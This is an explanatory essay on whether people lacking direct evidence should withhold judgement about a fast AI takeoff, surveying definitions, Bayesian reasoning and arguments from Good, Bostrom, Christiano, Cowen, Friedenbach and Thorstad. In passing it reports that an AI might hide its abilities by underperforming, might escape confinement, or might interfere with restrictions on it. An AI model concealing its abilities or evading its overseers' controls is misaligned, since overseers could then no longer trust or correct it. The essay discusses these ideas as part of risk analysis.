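# Should someone without direct evidence withhold judgement about a fast AI takeoff?

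## What is being asked, and why direct evidence is missing

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expect a fast takeoff, lasting about a year or less. Others expect a gradual one, lasting several years or decades, with large visible effects along the way. Most people who come across this disagreement have never studied AI, and nobody has seen a complete takeoff. So no one can estimate the chance of a fast takeoff from records of past takeoffs, the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire from records of past fires.

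When AI reaches human level is a separate question from how fast it improves afterwards. A person can expect human-level AI within two years followed by a gradual takeoff, or late in the century followed by a takeoff of a few weeks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, note that even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which very capable AI arrives early, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. The question about speed is therefore how probable it is that, if AI does reach human level, the takeoff after it lasts a year or less.

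### The intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a sufficiently good machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its standard form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The phrase now names the proposed cause of a fast takeoff, in which AI improves AI research and each gain speeds up the next.

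A person can accept every premise of Good's argument and still expect a gradual takeoff, because the premises don't settle whether the next machine takes an afternoon or thirty years to design, or whether each design is harder to find than the last. Most later work on speed tries to fill this gap. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. It also describes four frictions that work against the loop: research yields diminishing returns, computing power and data are limited, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time.

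### What counts as fast

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The research group AI Impacts finds these categories consistent with common usage, but adds that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. This makes takeoff speed hard to measure, because measuring it requires a defined start and end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent proponent of the fast view, expected the process to take between a few hours and a few years depending on where the measurement began, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

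Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure the economy instead. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years, while doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be an unprecedented economic upheaval, and the term does not imply that people would have decades to adapt.

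More recent definitions use the pace of AI research. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), uses milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the Project's estimate that an unregulated lab working at full speed would take 1.5 years to get from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period may well start before Bostrom's does, since an AI could automate coding and still fall short of people at other tasks, so the 1.5 years and the "minutes to days" are estimates of different quantities.

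A small calculation shows how a takeoff can be slow by one definition and fast by another. The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part that is not. A reply beneath the post, apparently by Christiano, assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is the sum of the two parts. If human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1 and the total about 101. With a little ordinary growth in the human part, total output doubles over those four years, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow by the test.

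If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of world output comes when AI output rises from 12.5 to 125 and the total from 112.5 to 225. Over the four years before that, AI had added only about an eighth to world output, so no four-year doubling came first and the takeoff is fast. Yet AI output grew at a steady rate in both cases.

Good evidence that AI output is growing tenfold a year would support a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. It would be much weaker evidence of a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, because a company can multiply its sales by selling the same system to more customers without making it more capable. The reverse is also possible. Sarma and colleagues point out that capabilities could rise quickly inside laboratories before deployment, in which case a takeoff that was fast in calendar time would not appear in the output figures.

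Estimates of the chance of a fast takeoff depend heavily on how "fast" is defined. In the reply to the forum post, the writer uses the same evidence to give a 40–50% chance to a fast takeoff by the economic test, with most of that probability close to the boundary, and less than 10% to a near-instant leap. A workable middle course is to call a takeoff fast if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in about a year or less, and to name the measure when using a different one.

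### Credences and how evidence moves them

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Someone who gives a fast takeoff one chance in five has a prior of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4.

Bayes' rule tells that person how far to move when evidence arrives. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

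posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a leading laboratory announces that AI systems now do most of its research, and a reader judges such an announcement 60% probable if a fast takeoff lies ahead and 20% probable if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 3. Prior odds of 1 to 4 become posterior odds of 3 to 4, so the reader's credence in a fast takeoff rises from 20% to 3/7, or about 43%.

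The same announcement barely changes a more sceptical reader's estimate. If their prior is one in a thousand, odds of 1 to 999 become 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. Bayes' rule does not supply the prior, and much of the dispute over takeoff is about where the prior should come from when nobody has a record to draw on. Each fact also counts only once. A second, independent piece of evidence with a ratio of 3 would raise the first reader's odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, but a newspaper story about the same announcement would add almost nothing.

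### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence is observation of the event itself or of close repeats of it. All other relevant evidence is indirect. A manufacturer who has run ten thousand light bulbs until they failed has direct evidence about how long the next one will last. There is no such record for takeoff. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, counts "exactly zero instances", as of November 2025, of the intelligence explosion that Good described sixty years earlier.

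The count is right, but its weight as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. For most of those sixty years no machine could do a meaningful share of AI research, so people who believed in a fast takeoff and people who believed in a gradual one both expected to see no explosion. Because both sides thought this outcome nearly certain, the ratio is close to 1 and the outcome hardly shifts the odds. It is stronger evidence against forecasts of an explosion by a date that has passed. It would also be stronger evidence against a fast takeoff if machines able to do most of the research had existed for years without speeding it up.

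Direct evidence about a fast takeoff is unavailable for several reasons. A takeoff begins only once AI is at roughly human level. It may happen only once, which would leave no close repeats to study, and it is disputed whether the Industrial Revolution or the evolution of the human brain is similar enough to stand in for one. The evidence would also come too late, since an observer who has seen a fast takeoff finish no longer needs to forecast it. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that under the most compressed schedules there may be very little time to observe first and revise policy afterwards.

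Some of the relevant evidence may be hidden. AI laboratories hold the most informative data on AI's part in AI research, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes. Yudkowsky has given two further reasons to expect few visible signs before a fast takeoff. Regulation can keep middling AI products off the market, so that they never show up in economic statistics, and an AI that would gain from concealment could perform below its real ability. If either is right, the absence of visible signs is only weak evidence against a fast takeoff. It is still not evidence for one, and the hypothesis is hard to test if every year without signs can be explained away.

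Indirect evidence is plentiful. It includes the growth of past economies, the record of other inventions, expert opinion and the performance of current AI systems. Sarma and colleagues regard measurements of AI's contribution to AI research as the most direct evidence available, but even these are indirect by the strict definition, because they concern the proposed cause of a takeoff rather than a takeoff. The difference matters because, as the review explains, a laboratory might automate more and more of its research merely to keep progress at its present pace.

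### Two ways of using indirect evidence

Someone who takes the outside view predicts how a new case will go from how similar past cases usually went, without modelling the new case's details. The past cases they choose for comparison are called the reference class. For AI takeoff, they might look at how long earlier economic revolutions took.

Taking the inside view means predicting a case by reasoning about the causes and parts of that case. Someone who takes it might ask how much of AI research a machine can do, how quickly better machines would follow, and what would slow this down.

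An outside view predicts from a reference class of past cases, and someone with enough classes to choose from can argue for almost any answer. They could say AI will develop slowly because computers did, or quickly because the atomic bomb did. This problem is known as "reference class tennis". An inside view relies on a causal model instead of an analogy, but the model can leave out the one factor that matters, and its user may have no way of noticing.

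### How the question arose

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky took these two approaches in a 2008 debate about the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson, who had projected future growth from past economic transitions, expected AI to arrive as farming and industry had, through many inventions by many people, each of which others could build on. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers built human-like AI, it would very quickly become superintelligent through added computing power and its own contributions. They held another debate, this time live, in 2011 and did not settle the question.

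By 2015 critics were complaining that beliefs like Yudkowsky's in a fast takeoff rested on thought experiments rather than observation. This objection to how the beliefs were justified also applied to confident predictions of a gradual takeoff, though critics mostly raised it against predictions of a fast one.

Christiano's 2018 essay revived the gradualist case, and he and Yudkowsky debated it at length in late 2021. Christiano argued mainly that a slightly worse version of any powerful technology usually comes first and is already useful. Yudkowsky answered that progress can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on the measures people care about. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this reply with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while its later rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

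In 2023 the dispute turned to whether anyone should give probabilities at all. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that AI had brought "radical uncertainty", meaning that nobody can foresee where such a large change will lead. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that being unable to predict an outcome is no reason to expect a harmless one. They were arguing about the danger from AI in general, but the same disagreement arises over the speed of a takeoff.

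Unlike earlier arguments, those of autumn 2026 could draw on measurements. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible, but they called that evidence mixed and in some cases indirect. In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors unaided, less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. Many readers of the finding shortened their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. It is less clear how much the finding should change forecasts of takeoff speed,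 since a doubled pace of research is compatible with both an explosion and a long, steady climb.

Someone without direct evidence has five main answers to choose from:

- Withhold judgement, holding no definite credence in a fast takeoff, which differs both from holding 50% and from holding a low figure.
- Hold a very low credence, and raise it only when strong evidence arrives.
- Take the outside view and project from past transitions and inventions.
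- Take the inside view and reason from how AI research works.
- Compare the fast scenario with its alternative, asking what would have to be true for the takeoff to be gradual.

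## The case for withholding judgement

Mark Friedenbach made an early version of the case in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015). He was leaving LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI built around Yudkowsky's essays, and giving up a reading group he had been running on those essays. He complained that the essays contained firm conclusions about quantum physics and AI based on thought experiments alone. He argued that before people ask how probable an outcome is, they should ask how uncertain their calculated probability is. If it is too uncertain, the data support no conclusion, and the way to reduce the uncertainty is to build models of the subject and test them.

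### A rule for persuasive arguments

In the comments below the post, Friedenbach gave a rule for responding to a thought experiment that makes an improbable claim look true. People should first check whether their existing beliefs contradict one another, and then whether they have overlooked any data. If neither check explains why the argument seems convincing, they should look for an experiment that would settle the matter. If they cannot run one now, they should act as if they do not know which theory is true. Under this rule, they must not provisionally accept the conclusion just because the argument seemed convincing.

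He wrote that he could talk people into or out of almost any claim if they had no experimental evidence on it. One of his examples was the claim that an AI takeoff would be "hard, not soft, and basically uncontrollable".

Suppose a reader gives a fast takeoff a 5% chance and then finds Good's argument for an intelligence explosion convincing. When checking their beliefs for consistency, the reader might notice that they expect machines to do all of a researcher's work at low cost, yet expect research to continue at its present pace. That contradiction would be a legitimate reason to revise the 5%, as would any figures they had overlooked on how much AI already speeds up research. The reader cannot run the decisive experiment, which would be to hand a laboratory's research over to AI and measure how quickly it proceeds. Under the rule, the reader should make only those corrections and not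 revise the estimate further because the argument is persuasive.

The best reason for the rule is that good arguers can make either side sound right. If a skilled writer could make an equally convincing case whether or not a claim is true, the reader is equally likely to be convinced either way. The likelihood ratio of "I found this convincing" is then 1, so the reader's credence should not change. Friedenbach's historical example is ancient physics. Everything on Earth eventually comes to rest, so the Greeks took rest to be the natural state of things. Since the planets keep moving, they concluded that the heavens obey different laws.

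Other commenters cited Einstein as a counterexample because he reached relativity largely through thought experiments. Friedenbach, a trained physicist, replied that it was observation that proved Einstein right, and that physicists treat his later career as a warning because he spent decades following his intuition into dead ends. The commenters answered that Einstein could not have found a correct theory by picking at random, so his reasoning must have helped him find it. That seems right, and it means that a good argument can have a likelihood ratio above 1. The size of the ratio depends on how well the person judging the argument can spot a bad one. Someone who has never studied AI will struggle to do that, so the rule suits an outsider better than an expert.

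### The asteroid comparison

Friedenbach's example of a well-handled risk is an asteroid impact. Once astronomers took impacts seriously, they listed what they did not know and set out to learn it. They built telescopes to learn the orbits and masses of asteroids that cross Earth's path, and used space probes and meteorites to learn what the objects are made of. Researchers fired high-speed projectiles at test ranges to measure the damage different materials do at different speeds and angles. They had also crashed at least one probe into a comet to see how the comet's path changed. Friedenbach wanted similar experiments on how AI agents form their goals and which ways of confining an AI work.

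In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain how such measurements become a probability. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency they can work out how often much larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, show how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the skies long enough to ruin world agriculture. Together, the two results give the probability of such a catastrophe, even though nobody has observed one.

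The asteroid case therefore supports measuring and modelling, but not waiting for direct evidence, because the estimate of impact risk does not depend on any. For takeoff, there is no trusted way to extrapolate from small cases to large ones. A laboratory can measure that AI has sped up its research by a fifth, but no known law connects a speed-up of that size to the chance of a runaway one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard asteroids as an exception because an impact is purely physical, whereas the unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance.

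One commenter pointed out that Friedenbach, who had complained about reasoning by analogy, was now reasoning by analogy from asteroids to AI. Others observed that a hypothesis must gain a good deal of credibility before anyone pays to test it. In one commenter's illustrative example, moving a hypothesis from ten million to one against to 99 to 1 against takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 100,000, while moving it from there to 99 to 1 in favour takes only about 10,000. Friedenbach denied that choosing a hypothesis to test makes it any likelier. But a funder with no leanings about which hypotheses are likelier would have no reason to spend money on asteroid telescopes rather than on a watch for alien invaders.

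### Technologies nobody foresaw

Friedenbach thought that experiments could eventually settle such questions. Cowen's agnosticism goes further. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. The press helped bring about the scientific revolution and the wars of religion. He thinks people can predict the short term imperfectly, but not what follows. He writes that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" to forecasts of AI catastrophe.

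He also explains why argument misleads people here. Destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments a society makes to cope. The longer people reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become and the more they believe they can foresee it. A similar bias could distort beliefs about takeoff speed. A fast takeoff is easy to describe because it has one mechanism, while a gradual one involves thousands of firms, regulators and supply problems that few people can picture in detail. Someone who finds the fast scenario more vivid should discount it for that reason.

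Cowen's historical evidence applies less well to takeoff speed. It shows that people failed to foresee how technologies would change society, whereas takeoff speed is about how long one stage of a technology's development lasts. The example of the printing press does not show that people at the time would have badly misjudged how quickly presses would improve. Cowen also says that under radical agnosticism "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". That may be true of detailed scenarios, but it cannot be true of both answers to a question with only two possible answers. If a takeoff happens, it will last either about a year or less, or longer than that. The probabilities of these two outcomes add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

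### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim about how governments use forecasts. They recognise three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for the risk of human extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as car insurers do. Their estimates might differ by only about 20% depending on which set of past drivers they use, which is good enough for the business. For extinction by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no set of past events similar enough to use.

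A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts and otherwise behaves predictably. Nobody has a model of AI's future that is nearly as reliable.

That leaves personal judgement, and estimates vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and people with strong forecasting records gave 0.38%. The AI expert at the 75th percentile gave 12%, at least a hundred times the figure given by the forecaster at the 25th percentile. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

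Track records do not show which forecasters to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but detecting the flaw would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

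The doubts about past cases and about theory apply less fully to takeoff speed. There are earlier economic transitions to compare it with and quantitative models of AI research, though nobody has confirmed that either is a good guide. The argument about scoring matters only to people who think a fast takeoff extremely improbable. If the dispute is between 5% and 50%, a few dozen forecasts of other events would expose a forecaster who habitually confused the two, but they could not show whether skill at those forecasts extends to takeoff.

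Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones, such as performance on particular tests or effects on the economy, but warn that loose definitions can make such forecasts worthless. A public forecasting site gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number because the question's criteria required only good marks in graduate exams, but they thought the forecast was of little use to policymakers. Forecasts of takeoff speed could also be worthless if they define takeoff loosely.

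Their conclusion also rests on the political principle that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They accept AI risk forecasting as an academic activity and say it may help private decision makers. This doesn't imply that an individual should avoid forming a credence in a fast takeoff. They also apply their caution unevenly, because they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented beneath the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions, so they could hardly be confident of that prediction either.

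### What "withholding" can mean

People who say they withhold judgement on a fast takeoff can mean different things. One person may have no opinion. Another may have an opinion that is too vague to express as a number. A third may give a probability of about 20% if asked, but think no government should act on that estimate.

The philosopher Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that withholding judgement takes more than lacking a belief. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they were not withholding judgement about it. Thinking about the question is not enough either. Friedman describes two readers who consider whether her mother served on the jury in a bank robbery trial in 1970. One sees that he has no relevant evidence and withholds judgement. The other starts to think it through, but a plumber arrives and he forgets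 the question. Neither has a belief about it, but only the first has taken a stand, which Friedman calls "committed indecision". By this standard, most people are not withholding judgement about takeoff speed, because they have never considered it or gave up halfway through an article on it.

Friedman allows that a person who suspends judgement may favour one side, so long as they have not decided that it is true. Friedenbach's own practice fits this description. He had weak evidence for one of two theories of personal identity, but could not tell which was correct. He still chose to have his body frozen rather than his brain chemically preserved, because freezing would work on either theory.

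In a later paper, *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, Friedman (2024) argues that people suspend judgement about questions, not statements. A person can suspend judgement about what the Earth's core is made of without having heard of every substance it might contain. Likewise, someone can suspend judgement about how long a takeoff will last without having a view on each possible length. Friedman adds that suspending judgement resembles curiosity because it involves an interest in the answer, though not necessarily an active search for it. The philosopher Matt McGrath disagrees. He points out that people can also suspend inquiry, for instance because they expect better evidence next year. In *Being neutral*, he treats agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgement as three separate ways of being neutral.

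On either view, suspending judgement differs from having a credence of 50%. A gambler who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads has a definite opinion about the coin, and will refuse a bet at worse than even odds. Friedman argues that no precise credence amounts to suspending judgement. In *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022), Andrew del Rio disputes part of Friedman's argument but accepts its conclusion.

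Someone without direct evidence might believe only that the chance of a fast takeoff is well above 1% and well below 90%. If pressed for a single figure, they would have to give one more precise than their evidence justifies. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that there is little empirical evidence on catastrophic AI risk. He says experts' best guesses may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts need not ask for them as probabilities, and recommends other tools for handling the uncertainty.

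People who withhold judgement in these different ways will respond differently to new evidence. Someone with no prior cannot use Bayes' rule to decide when to stop withholding. Someone with a vague opinion can raise or lower their whole range of probabilities. Someone who has a probability but will not base policy on it can update as usual, and only has to decide how good the evidence must be before a government should act. Friedenbach comes closest to suspending judgement in Friedman's sense, while Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using the numbers in policy. Cowen calls himself an agnostic, but he also says that every specific scenario is unlikely, which is an estimate.

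### Is 3,339,799 a prime number?

Friedenbach claimed that people should not change their beliefs because of an argument. A commenter in the thread offered a counterexample, asking how probable it is that 3,339,799 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. A naive person who knew only that there are two possible answers might say 50%.

A little number theory gives a better estimate. Near a large number *n*, about one number in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 3,339,799, the logarithm is about 15, so the probability that it is prime is about 7%.

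The digits supply more information. The number ends in 9, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it, and its digits add up to 43, so 3 does not either. The share of all numbers that escape division by 2, 3 and 5 is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5, or 4/15. Every large prime is among them, so the probability rises by a factor of 15/4:

0.067 × 3.75 ≈ 0.25

The credence has gone from 50% to 7% to 25% without an experiment, and each change was an improvement. Someone who stayed at 50% and bet at even odds that numbers of this size were prime would lose about 93% of the bets.

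Friedenbach answered that finding out how primes are distributed counts as an experiment, but that this is true only of mathematics. He wrote that people must seek evidence from outside their own heads to answer questions about the real world.

In number theory, a conclusion is secure if the steps are valid, whereas valid reasoning about takeoff can start from a false premise about how research works, and only observation will reveal it. Even in mathematics, a series of good steps can lead away from the truth for a long time. Someone checking whether 3,339,799 is prime by testing larger and larger primes would find that none below 1,289 divides it. About nine in ten numbers of this size that pass so many tests are prime, so their credence should by then be near 90%. But the next test shows that the number is not prime, since 1,289 × 2,591 = 3,339,799. A takeoff forecaster has to stop partway,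 without a final check of this kind.

But the reply does not justify a ban on updating from arguments. An argument can show people consequences of their beliefs about the real world that they had not worked out. Friedenbach's own rule permits this, since it includes looking for contradictions and overlooked data. When a commenter listed cases of people who had failed to see what their own knowledge implied, Friedenbach said that this was exactly the kind of reasoning he favoured. The remaining dispute is whether the arguments for a fast takeoff draw out what is already known about research and computers or depend on unstated assumptions that nobody has tested, and this has to be settled separately for each argument. One commenter took the first view of arguments about AI risk in general, and said that the reasoning merely goes further than Friedenbach thinks sensible.

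### From "unknown" to "fine"

Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), accused Cowen of a different mistake, which is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He gave the example of astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't conclude that there was no need to worry.

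Alexander considers three more sensible readings of Cowen. In one, Cowen means that very few things have ever threatened to wipe out humanity, so the estimate of the risk should stay very low without a strong argument for raising it. Alexander replies that no such record exists for starships or for AI smarter than people, and that choosing a different record can give a different answer. For instance, one could count the species that more intelligent successors replaced.

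Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities, and so has a chance of about 1%. That follows only if all hundred are equally likely, and they may not be. If counting possibilities were enough, people could make the starship seem as safe as they liked by listing more things the aliens might want, such as to sell us technology, buy uranium or convert us to their religion.

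Alexander also considers a rule that a claim nobody can prove has a probability of zero. He compares it with doctors saying, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, and the virus did spread that way. He argues that people must make a best guess when proof is missing, and he thinks total uncertainty would mean a probability of 50%.

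Cowen has an answer to part of this objection. Alexander quotes much of his essay but omits the passage that its recommendation depends on. In that passage, he argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" option. He sees the choice as one between upheaval with the benefits of AI and upheaval without them, possibly with China in the lead. He is comparing two uncertain futures without inferring that the unknown is safe. Cowen also supports work on making AI safe and has helped to fund it.

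The comparison still needs a forecast. If the chance of extinction were 33%, as Alexander estimates, the benefits of AI would have to be extraordinary to justify going ahead. Cowen's argument therefore depends on extinction being unlikely, but his essay offers little support for that beyond the remark that it is one distant possibility among many. His recommendation to "take the plunge" goes further than agnosticism because it requires something close to the step from "unknown" to "fine".

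With takeoff speed, the corresponding mistake is to conclude from "nobody knows" that takeoff will be gradual. People easily make this mistake because a gradual takeoff resembles ordinary life and seems to need no defence. Someone who says they have no view, but bases every plan on having years to adjust, has in practice sided with a gradual takeoff.

### Tests that run the risk

Friedenbach's rule relies on experiments, but some hypotheses are dangerous to test. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, take no position on whether AI will cause human extinction. They point out that nobody should test the hypothesis directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Even gathering indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which increases the danger if it is real.

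The problem had come up in 2015, when Friedenbach urged researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, to build an ordinary human-level AI and study it. A commenter replied that there might be only a narrow gap between an AI too weak to teach them much and one too capable to confine. The only sure way to find out whether a system could escape confinement would be to confine it and see.

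The decisive test of takeoff speed would be to let AI improve AI without restraint and measure how long the process takes. If it took a few months, the experiment would itself be a fast takeoff. Weaker tests are safer, and outsiders don't need to commission them, because AI companies are already automating parts of their research for commercial reasons. But these tests cover only the early stages of the process, and the dispute is about the later ones. Nobody has yet learned to predict the later stages of AI progress from the early ones, as astronomers learned to predict the paths of asteroids from early observations.

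Kovarik and colleagues find difficulties with relying on theory too. They imagine a debate about whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle that debate, however accurate it is in other ways. Similarly, a model used to test an argument about human extinction caused by AI must include whatever the argument depends on, such as an AI able to interfere with the restrictions placed on it. Each such feature makes the model harder to analyse, and they suggest that the dynamics behind the risk may be invisible to current scientific methods. Models of takeoff have to meet the same standard. For example, a model that holds the difficulty of research constant cannot be used to test the argument that takeoff will be gradual because new ideas are getting harder to find.

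Someone who strictly follows the advice to wait for a decisive experiment may still be withholding judgement when a fast takeoff begins. This weakens the advice, though none of this shows that a fast takeoff is likely.

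## The case for a very low credence until strong evidence is given

Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 1% chance has made a judgement about it. They are 99% confident that, if AI reaches human level, the takeoff will last longer than a year or so. They regard odds of 99 to 1 against a fast takeoff as fair, so they would bet on it at 150 to 1 and against it at 50 to 1. A person who withholds judgement can turn down both bets. Someone at 1% also has a prior they can update with Bayes' rule, so they don't need to wait for a decisive experiment before changing their mind.

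Some claims clearly deserve a very low credence, and the question is whether a fast takeoff is one of them. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea starts with a low probability because it is so ambitious. The blogger Alexander Kruel argues that it requires too many separate things to be true.

### Thorstad's premises

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks a more extreme claim than a takeoff of a year or less. In the version he considers, AI systems improve their own general intelligence until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten) and humanity's fate depends on them. His argument has five steps:

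1. The hypothesis requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate, and to keep doing so over several orders of magnitude.
2. This is an extraordinary claim, by which he means one with a low prior probability.
3. An extraordinary claim needs strong evidence before it deserves much credence.
4. The leading philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not supply that evidence.
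5. For now, therefore, people should give the hypothesis a low credence.

At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Most advocates of a fast takeoff therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the quantity approaches infinity at a fixed date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

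Thorstad gives world population as an example of growth that did not last. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 a famous model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Likewise, evidence that AI improvement is now accelerating would not show that the acceleration will last through a thousandfold increase.

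He gives four more reasons for doubt: research yields diminishing returns, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, growth runs into physical limits, and intelligence appears to rise more slowly than computing power. A reader can use these reasons to justify the low prior, or start from a higher prior and treat them as evidence against the hypothesis, but doing both would count them twice.

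Thorstad puts no number on his conclusion, but he writes that the hypothesis's falsity "should be uncontroversial", which suggests a credence far below 50%. In a forum comment on his critical papers, he explained that by calling arguments inconclusive he means to let readers decide what probabilities follow. He has also softened his description of the growth assumptions, from "implausible" in the abstract of a 2022 working paper with the same title to "undersupported" in the published abstract. An implausible claim deserves a low credence, but someone might reasonably give an undersupported one 30%. The published paper still depends on the stronger word, because a footnote defines "extraordinary" as "implausible".

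### Chalmers's argument from design ability

Chalmers argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, which builds one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. After 73 generations, the machines are a thousand times more intelligent than humans. If each percentage gain is instead only nine-tenths of the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence levels off at about 2.65 times the human level. An intelligence explosion therefore requires the gains to stay proportionate, or nearly so, for many generations.

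Chalmers's evidence is a comparison between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. He describes the difference in their design abilities as relatively small, yet it enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important.

Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can agree that small improvements in designers once led to large improvements in machines, and still expect the effect to fade. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such machines. Chalmers could avoid that problem by making the argument entirely about design ability, but he would then have to show that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average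 person, and that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

### Bostrom's argument from effort and difficulty

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion occurs if optimisation power stays high while recalcitrance is low.

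Thorstad works through Bostrom's five reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Three of them describe ordinary ways to improve an AI: streamlining a computer emulation of a human brain, training an AI on something as large as the Library of Congress, and giving an AI better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, for example, and it "has only taken us so far".

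Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, and that an AI might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad answers that these suggestions only restate the hypothesis and need evidence themselves.

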